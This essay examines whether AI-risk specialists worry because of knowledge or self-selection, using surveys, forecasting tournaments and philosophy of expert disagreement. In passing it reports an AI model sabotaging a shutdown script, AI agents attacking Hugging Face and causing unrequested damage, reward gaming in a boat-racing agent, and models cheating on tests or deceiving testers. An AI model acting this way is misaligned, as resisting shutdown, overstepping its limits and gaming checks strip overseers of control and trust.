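Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public. The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds, because lawyers list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect a company from lawsuits. The warning is also a poor advertisement, since few investors want shares in a company that might contribute to a catastrophe.

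Some executives have probably used fear of AI to attract attention, though they may also believe what they say. Sincere worry is a much simpler explanation than marketing for most of the employees who have spoken out, especially those who criticised their own companies by name.

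## Do specialists worry because they know more, or did worry make them specialists?

Both are probably true, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. People who already worry about AI have more reason to join the field, and this alone could produce most of the gap in worry between specialists and other researchers. Hearing the arguments also makes some newcomers more worried, at least for a while. But sceptics who typically spent 80 hours on the subject, and could summarise the case for worry well, barely changed their estimates of the risk.

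### One field, two possible histories

If specialists worry because they know more, people should become more worried as they study the subject, including people who never wanted to study it. If worry led them to specialize, they should have been more worried than their classmates before they began, and studying should have changed their level of worry little.

Selection alone can make most specialists very worried, even when few researchers are worried to begin with. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of 100,000 AI researchers are very worried about existential risk, and 2 percent of the worried and 0.1 percent of the rest become specialists. The 10,000 worried researchers then supply 200 specialists, and the other 90,000 supply 90. So 200 of the 290 specialists, or 69 percent, are very worried, even though studying the subject changed nobody's mind. This share depends on the worried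 being 20 times as likely as the rest to become specialists. If they were only five times as likely, it would be 36 percent.

Learning about AI could also produce a field in which 200 of 290 specialists are very worried. Suppose worry has no influence on who joins, so only 29 are very worried when they arrive. If 171 of the other 261 then become very worried through their studies, the total reaches 200. A survey of today's specialists would get the same answers whether worry led them to join or study made them worried.

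Real careers often combine the two. A student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds it convincing and applies for a fellowship was worried before she became a specialist, but because of something she had learned. Asking specialists what they think doesn't help much either. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* included only people who were already concerned and spent at least part of their working time on the problem. This makes them experts, as AI Impacts notes, but it also means their answers can't show how the same evidence would affect someone who started out indifferent.

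### The least familiar are the least concerned

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI experts know the ideas behind worry about existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies (about 10 percent). Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship Field was working on.

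Of the respondents, 47 percent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23 percent said the same of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The figure was 21 percent for instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. It was 8 percent for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The 21 percent are those who claimed to know instrumental convergence at least fairly well, although Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had "heard of" it.

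The people least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

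Selection could explain the correlation just as well, because people who worry about a subject read about it. The terms also come largely from the worried community. People who can explain what "trine" means in astrology probably believe in astrology more than the average person does, but that doesn't mean others doubt horoscopes because they don't know the term.

A handful of people may have produced most of the correlation. Field's percentages for respondents' jobs are consistent with 86 people, only eight of them in AI safety, and the safety researchers' average scores are consistent with just seven people. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these seven also scored 2.5 points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores on that scale had a standard deviation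 of 1.3 (both figures are guesses), a correlation of about −0.2 would appear even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation for academics alone would be an easy check.

One part of the survey could in principle show whether learning about AI risk makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about it. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Few people would completely change their view of the future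 after five minutes' reading anyway.

### An evening at Harvard

Most evidence about how views change comes from surveying people before and after they hear the case for worrying. Kestin and Soares did this in March 2026 at the Harvard event about Soares's book. After a talk of about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean probability they gave for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. That rise is small compared with the gap between this audience and AI researchers at large before the talk, and that gap must come mostly from who chose to attend.

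Newcomers' estimates rose most, as we would expect if learning more about the subject makes people worry more. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, estimates rose by an average of three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

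Before the event, however, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than people who knew less. This may not contradict Field's finding, because the audience chose to attend. Someone who had barely heard of the problem and saw no danger in AI had little reason to spend an evening on it. Without such people, the audience could show no link between familiarity and worry even if one exists in the wider population.

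Many answers are missing too. About 180 people attended, but only 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Forty answered only the first, and some of them may have left unpersuaded. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points, which is hard to believe.

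The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. People who have just listened to a speaker may give him the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Others may guess differently the second time. Asking a similar audience the same questions before and after a lecture on black holes would show how much answers change without any argument about AI. Soares also co-wrote this study of his own persuasiveness, and it measured opinions only on the evening of the talk.

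### Arguing with researchers one at a time

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a researcher who wanted to interest more scientists in alignment, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Most had not sought out the subject. According to *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from NeurIPS and ICML submissions. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* says that Gates cold-emailed people and paid them to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers then said whether the arguments seemed valid.

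Gates wrote to 86 of them five or six months later, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent had done something new at work because of it. That is a large effect for one conversation, but the follow-up question didn't ask which way beliefs had moved, so a researcher who now found the arguments weaker than he had assumed could also answer yes. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since Gates was the one who had argued with them.

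During the interviews, Gates asked 58 of the 97 participants whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. Gates warns that this figure is inflated because the people asked were not chosen at random. Even if everyone else would have said no, about a quarter of the 97 changed their minds about something.

Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Field found the same ambiguous pattern. Those who rejected the arguments had, on average, a lower h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, and people at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic. This counts against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people who don't understand machine learning. However, Gates looked through dozens of graphs, so some of the correlations will be due to chance.

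Being persuaded and joining the field were also separate steps. None of the people who later did something new at work had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment. Researchers who considered alignment work mostly wanted projects close to what they were already doing. The field therefore selects for people who have suitable skills and the freedom to change topics, as well as for people who are worried.

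### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had from June to October 2022 to change one another's minds. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. According to Hadshar, the tournament had four stages, and participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

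| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not substantially change either side's forecasts (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will soon find out who is right. As evidence, they note that people who saw a high risk from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but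 not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Selection clearly shaped the expert group. An announcement on an effective altruism forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to apply by answering questions about their views on existential risk. According to the report, as quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. That pattern could reflect a general readiness to expect disaster, and is hard to explain by technical knowledge of AI.

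But the failure to persuade is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the discussion seems to have been poor. In the same comments, participants complained that they often waited more than a week for feedback and that their teams consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Many people can't have heard the other side's best case from someone who could answer questions about it.

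### Eighty hours of argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2023. He wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive follow-up on AI alone that April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024.

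The researchers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The researchers matched them with 11 concerned participants, mostly people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worry and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

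The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the others had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so billions of people living permanently under AI rule would not qualify.

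This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, that anyone who properly studies the case becomes worried. The sceptics had studied it, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But the institute had chosen sceptics whose estimates were still below 1 percent after the tournament, which left out anyone the tournament had persuaded. The follow-up shows that well-informed sceptics exist, but not how many people would remain sceptical after 80 hours of study.

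Researchers in other fields can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of researchers from various fields who had worked on joint projects with their scientific opponents said that anyone's beliefs had shifted. Another 41 percent or so said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and concerned participants would become less worried if none did. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, because almost all of their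 disagreement was about something that no test in the next few years would settle.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance.

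The rest came from more general beliefs. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and they were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. People probably hold such views long before they read anything about AI. If people who trust theoretical arguments are more likely to worry about AI and to join the field, they will be overrepresented in it, whether or not their trust is justified.

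### What happened to the forecasts

Both projects predate most of today's AI systems, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7 percent probability to the progress that occurred on four measures, while experts gave it 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

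The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green technology, but there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better forecasts about AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect more from technology, rather than greater knowledge.

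Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were about as worried about existential risk as inaccurate ones. So far, the results give no reason to prefer either side's view of the long term. On the institute's 2026 panel, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are much closer than in 2022, at 5 and 2.4 percent. But the superforecasters' figure has changed little, so the gap probably shrank mainly because the institute asked a far broader group of experts.

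### The opposite selection

Selection also affects people who aren't worried. Someone who reads one article about AI risk and finds it silly is unlikely to read ten more, so she will know little about the subject even if more reading would only have confirmed her opinion. Sceptics who know the literature well should therefore be rare whether or not the arguments are good.

AI researchers at large are not a neutral group to compare specialists with either, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a reason not to build it. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 students who could become AI researchers, 20 percent are very worried. If half of the worried students choose another career and everyone else goes ahead, 10,000 of the remaining 90,000 are very worried, or 11 percent. The 10 percent in the earlier example could also result from worried people staying away. Kestin and Soares likewise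 suggest that career choice may lower AI researchers' estimates of the risk.

Money and pride may have the same effect. Someone paid well to make AI more capable will not enjoy concluding that her work endangers everyone, so she may look harder for flaws in arguments for that conclusion. Safety workers have the opposite incentive, because their jobs would lose much of their purpose if the danger turned out to be small.

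If salaries strongly affected how much researchers worry, those in industry should be less worried than academics, but the evidence is mixed. Industry researchers were less worried in Field's survey, which included only about 14 of them. They were more worried in AI Impacts' much larger 2022 survey, according to an analysis Gates cites, and Gates's own interviews found no clear difference. Industry researchers may also see new systems earlier, and if this makes them more worried, it could hide an effect of pay.

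### Which study would settle it?

The obvious way to study this is to ask people to estimate the risk before they have met the arguments, then follow them for years. The final gap between specialists and everyone else would combine the gap at the start, which is selection, with whatever arose later. Suppose future specialists begin at 15 percent and end at 25, while everyone else stays at 5. Selection would then account for 10 points of the final 20-point gap.

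A study that followed ordinary doctoral students would need a very large sample. In the invented population, 290 of 100,000 researchers became specialists, so 2,000 students would yield about six. It would be more practical to start with people signing up for their first course on AI safety, because a much larger share of them will join the field. They have already shown some interest, so the study should compare them with classmates who didn't sign up.

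A study of this question would also have to track people who leave the field. If 100 newcomers all put the risk at 10 percent, and studying the subject raises half of them to 20 percent and lowers the other half to zero, the average stays at 10. But if the reassured half then leaves for other jobs, every remaining specialist puts the risk at 20 percent and can truthfully report that studying the subject made them more worried.

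To find out how studying AI risk changes people's views, researchers would have to assign courses at random. They could pay 600 machine-learning students to take part and give 200 a course on the case for worry, 200 an equally good course by informed sceptics, and 200 a course on an unrelated subject. The students would estimate the risk before the course, just after it and two years later. If only the course on the case for worry had a lasting effect, that would strongly support the idea that specialists worry because they know more. If the first two courses moved students equally far towards their teachers' opinions, specialists' worry might depend largely on whose course they happened to take first.

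The institute could now run a cheaper test by asking the same 22 people for new estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so new estimates would show whether the sceptics have become more worried since then.

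## Should a small specialist community's view count for more?

Specialists' views on how advanced AI systems might go wrong deserve extra weight, because few other people have studied that question closely. There is much less reason to trust their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, since nobody has a record of forecasting such events. They have no special authority on how much risk other people should have to bear.

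### Five tests for an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. She can't check their claims herself, but she may know something about how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

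A layperson can judge how well two experts argue without following every technical step. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although Goldman warns that the first may only be more practised at debating. Alignment specialists do well on this test against AI researchers at large, most of whom have never looked in detail at the case for worrying about existential risk. But they don't clearly do better than informed sceptics, such as those in the 2023 follow-up to the forecasting tournament, who could summarise that case well.

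The level of agreement within each group doesn't help much in deciding whose view should count for more, because estimates vary widely in both. The leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit all thought the danger was substantial, but people who think it is negligible are unlikely to become leaders in that field.

AI researchers at large have the better credentials on how to build a neural network. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, since examiners award it to people who have mastered what the examiners consider the basic methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers trust someone's technical work, but not that she can predict what will happen when companies deploy millions of such systems. A safety fellowship is closer to the subject, but the people who award it are mostly worried about AI risk already. A layperson can't simply follow the most eminent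 researchers either, since Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and LeCun is not.

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Safety researchers also have interests, and engineers at AI companies have interests on the opposite side. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggests that anyone who wants to convince sceptics should find an expert who leans the other way. By that standard, a warning from someone paid to make AI more powerful is better evidence than the same warning from a safety charity, and a safety researcher who thinks the danger is small deserves a careful hearing.

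Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something laypeople don't. This test can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. Laypeople have to judge the specialists by their smaller predictions instead.

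### Builders and forecasters

Training a language model teaches someone a lot about what the next model may be able to do, but much less about how governments, criminals and rival companies will respond to it. Similarly, a car engineer in 1900 could have said how fast a car might go in ten years, but would have had no particular advantage in predicting suburbs, drive-in cinemas or a million road deaths a year.

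It can be hard to tell which experts are best placed to answer a question. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists would have been right because the answer depended on the physics of atomic nuclei. In another of his examples, astronomers agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but wrongly thought space travel infeasible because they didn't know what rockets could do.

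Lewis suggests working out for oneself how the parts of an argument fit together, and asking the appropriate experts about each part. Carlsmith's six claims can be divided this way. AI researchers at large are well placed to judge whether highly capable planning systems will become possible. Economists know more about whether companies will have strong incentives to build them. Alignment researchers are the obvious people to ask how hard it is to stop such systems from seeking power. Whether a system that sought power could take it from everyone depends on computer security, military command and the behaviour of governments, and few AI or alignment researchers are experts in these subjects. Whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what makes a future good.

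Nobody is an expert on the whole argument. The specialists have probably thought longest about how its parts fit together, which is an advantage because estimating the probability of each claim means assuming the earlier ones are true. An economist who has never imagined a system that can do every job may reason well about today's incentives but poorly about a world with such a system.

Goldman also distinguishes between knowing the answers to a field's main questions and knowing the evidence and arguments that bear on them. Two people with opposite opinions can both be experts in the weaker sense of knowing the arguments, but at most one can be largely right. Most leading specialists are experts in that weaker sense, as are sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor. People disagree about whether the specialists are also right about the danger.

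### Climate scientists or theologians?

Supporters of deference often compare AI safety researchers with climate scientists, whom most educated people trust without checking their equations. Climate scientists also tend to worry about their subject, and many presumably chose it for that reason. But they published projections of warming in the 1970s and 1980s that anyone can now compare with measured temperatures, and most were close. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores provide further evidence, and the people who study them have different training and could catch one another's mistakes.

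The specialists have nothing like this for human extinction. They are in a better position on narrower questions, such as whether training can teach a model to deceive its testers, because they can run experiments. A fairer comparison is with a climate scientist who predicts that warming will bring down civilisation. She knows the physics, but her forecast also depends on harvests, migration and war, which she can't predict from thermometer readings.

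A less flattering comparison is with theologians. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists, while most philosophers of religion, who spend far more time on the arguments about God, are theists. Believers are more likely to make a career of the subject, much as worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, and few people conclude that the extra study revealed the truth to the philosophers of religion.

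The comparison is a good reason to discount the specialists' agreement, but not to ignore them. Lewis mostly discounts both the theism of philosophers of religion and the popularity of religion, but he still gives theism a probability of about 10 percent because some very thoughtful and well-informed people believe in God. AI specialists also make claims about machines that anyone with access to those machines can test, so the specialists can be judged partly on their track record.

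### When informed people disagree

Suppose two people with equally good eyesight watch the close finish of a horse race, and each sees a different horse win. Neither has reason to trust her own eyes more than the other's. The philosopher Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, on which a person should give the opinion of an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally likely to be right about the question, as much weight as her own. On this view, if an agnostic gives God a 50 percent chance of existing and an atheist who is her peer gives 10 percent, both should move to 30 percent.

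Elga's main argument is that any other policy would let people conclude without evidence that they are better judges than their peers. If each spectator trusted herself 70 percent of the time when they disagreed, then after a hundred disputed races she would be almost certain that she was the better judge, without having learned who won. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, adds that people don't always respond to their evidence as well as they could, and that being rational includes allowing for this. When an equally competent person reaches a different conclusion, that is a sign that one of the two has made a mistake.

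Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom is 70 percent confident of something and the other slightly less. Each recognises that the other's confidence is also reasonable, so it is hard to see why either must change. A defender of equal weight can answer that a body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly finds this less plausible the more finely one measures belief. It is hard to believe that the evidence about AI makes 7 percent reasonable and 8 percent a mistake. On Kelly's own view, the original evidence still counts alongside the fact that a peer disagrees, so a person who assessed it well may not have to move to the midpoint between the two estimates.

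The equal weight view also applies to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who believes it seems obliged to believe it less. Christensen admitted to the magazine 3:16 AM that he is less confident in this general approach than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in his field endorsed it, and probably still more confident than it permits. This is awkward for the theory but doesn't help anyone judge the risk from AI.

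Another objection is that the view would make people agnostic about nearly everything, because some clever, well-informed person disagrees with them on almost any controversial question. Elga answers that opponents in real disputes seldom consider each other peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so each already thinks the other has poor judgement on such matters. Disputes about AI look similar, since the two sides in the 2023 follow-up also differed in their more general beliefs, and each could cite these differences as reasons to discount the other.

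A member of the public usually has no settled view on those wider questions, so she can't use this way out. She is more like the outsider in one of Lewis's examples, who can't identify trees and asks two equally good judges whether a particular tree is an oak. One judge puts the probability at 80 percent and the other at 40, so the outsider should put it at 60. Lewis argues that the judges should do the same, and that in almost every case people should adopt the balance of opinion among their peers and superiors, counting their own impression as at most one more opinion.

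He recommends having little confidence in any answer when a field is divided, but he also suggests asking whether members of one group change their minds when they talk to the other. The evidence on this is mixed. Hinton and Bengio became worried late in their careers, but the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up hardly changed their views. Famous conversions are also a biased sample, since a researcher who quietly stops worrying is unlikely to make the news.

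Critics who dismiss the specialists as a self-selected group have to answer another of Lewis's questions, "How are you better?" Showing that an expert is biased doesn't make the critic more reliable. A software engineer who learns that selection has inflated the specialists' average has good reason to lower it, but not to replace it with her own first impression, which may have biases that nobody has studied.

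### Does anyone have special knowledge?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the more radical objection that there is no expertise in forecasting extinction from AI to defer to. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by using physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past events and no reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork.

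Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or higher, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. The forecasters' written explanations included speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI system that cools the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nothing makes forecasters' hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". Mizrahi makes a broader claim in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts who judge under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices.

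Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on other questions wouldn't make someone's estimate of existential risk much more credible. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her. Forecasters also lose very little under ordinary scoring rules when they overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the events' true probabilities ranged from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

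Those enormous numbers come mostly from the mix of questions. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, so the second forecaster's error rarely shows. A test that asked only about very unlikely events could reveal it. If she gave each of 500 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none of them happened, her forecasts would look bad, because if they were accurate, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7 percent. Such a test could therefore show whether forecasters generally exaggerate small risks. But it would use events such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and someone who did well on those might still be wrong about AI.

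Narayanan and Kapoor are also too sweeping about special knowledge. A researcher who has spent years testing whether models deceive their overseers knows things that a typical voter doesn't, and some of that knowledge bears directly on how hard alignment is. But nobody has a reliable way to get from the results of such tests to a probability of extinction.

The obvious reply is that people have to act even if nobody can know the probability. Suppose a safety law would cost $1 billion a year and remove a tenth of that year's risk of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The law pays for itself if the risk is above 1 in 10,000 a year. A government that considers only these costs and rejects the law is acting as if the risk were lower than that, which it can't know if the probability is unknowable.

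Narayanan and Kapoor needn't dispute this, since they don't claim that the risk is zero. They favour measures that make society more resilient, and stronger defences against hacking and pandemics are worth having whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. A government can adopt cheap measures of that kind without estimating p(doom). An estimate is harder to do without when a government is deciding whether to halt the most advanced training runs for several years, because a halt would be a very expensive mistake if the danger is tiny but might be well worth the cost if it is 10 percent.

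*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make people accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress well. If a specialist gives a 40 percent chance that some dangerous ability will appear by 2028, that forecast can be checked against what happened in a way that a warning of "a serious danger" can't.

### The specialists' record

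Some of the field's warnings have come true on a small scale. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that AI systems might game their rewards. That December, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race. The prediction was correct but not bold, because researchers had already seen simpler programs do similar things.

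In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that an OpenAI model had sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Other researchers suspected that unclear instructions had caused much of this behaviour, so it may not be evidence of the drive Omohundro described. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious example so far of what specialists had warned about, because OpenAI's agents did real damage that nobody had asked for.

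Specialists' wrong predictions are easy to find too. In 2001 Yudkowsky, then still trying to speed up AI, expected his own small institute to create an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though the delay might still have been a reasonable precaution. Specialists have also underestimated progress. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that, at the current rate of improvement, a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade, but one did so in less than three years.

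Nobody seems to have systematically scored all of the field's warnings. These examples can't replace that, because people remember the predictions that came true, and a community that publishes thousands of blog posts will get some right by luck. The best available comparison is the 2022 tournament, where the experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did but were no more accurate across all the settled questions.

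Even a genuinely correct prediction should change opinions only to the extent that the result would have surprised the other side. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' theory of power-seeking has a 20 percent chance of being right, and that some behaviour was 80 percent likely if the theory is right and 50 percent likely if it is wrong. When the behaviour appears, the odds for the theory rise from 1:4 to 1.6:4, and its probability rises from 20 to about 29 percent. A sceptic who says he expected machines to find loopholes in badly written rules needn't change his view even that much, though his claim would be more convincing if he had written down that expectation beforehand.

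The specialists' successful predictions are mostly about how AI systems behave and how fast they improve. None is about machines taking over the world, but they have some bearing on that risk, because a model that cheats on its tests is a small-scale example of what the specialists fear from a more capable one. One open question is whether developers could still catch and correct the fault in that model.

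### Numbers and independence

A large group isn't automatically a better guide than a small group of specialists. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers repeat it. In Goldman's analysis, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. This could be the case if, for example, she did her own experiment or checked his reasoning for flaws.

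In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies the general principle that copied agreement adds no evidence. If a follower checked the records of several gurus before choosing one, her agreement would give an outsider some evidence that this guru is reliable, even though she copied her belief entirely from him. But the agreement of a crowd that chose its guru because his views sounded right is little evidence of his reliability.

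A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of numbers. Suppose *n* people make estimates with the same error variance, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. The summit survey had 59 respondents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as 59 / 18.4, or about 3 independent people. AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers would also count as about 3 with the same correlation, because the result can never exceed 1/*r* however many people answer. A mixed panel of 339 people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 5, so it would be worth more than the 1,580.

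The correlation of 0.3 is only an example. Nobody can measure the real one without knowing the right answer, but it is surely well above zero among people who read the same essays and often depend on the same funders. AI researchers in general also share teachers and employers, and probably an enthusiasm for their subject.

Wide disagreement within a group doesn't prove that its members' errors are independent. The summit's answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the average would typically be off by about 3 points. If they had a correlation of 0.3, it would typically be off by about 16, because a shared error could push the answers too high or too low as a group while they still differed widely from one another.

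Lewis thinks this is a particular danger in the effective altruist and rationalist communities. He complains that their members are too confident when they disagree with outside experts and too deferential to a few leaders of their own. He recommends that people report what they would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion, and keep their final, more modest judgement for making decisions. Otherwise a survey can count the same leader's opinion many times.

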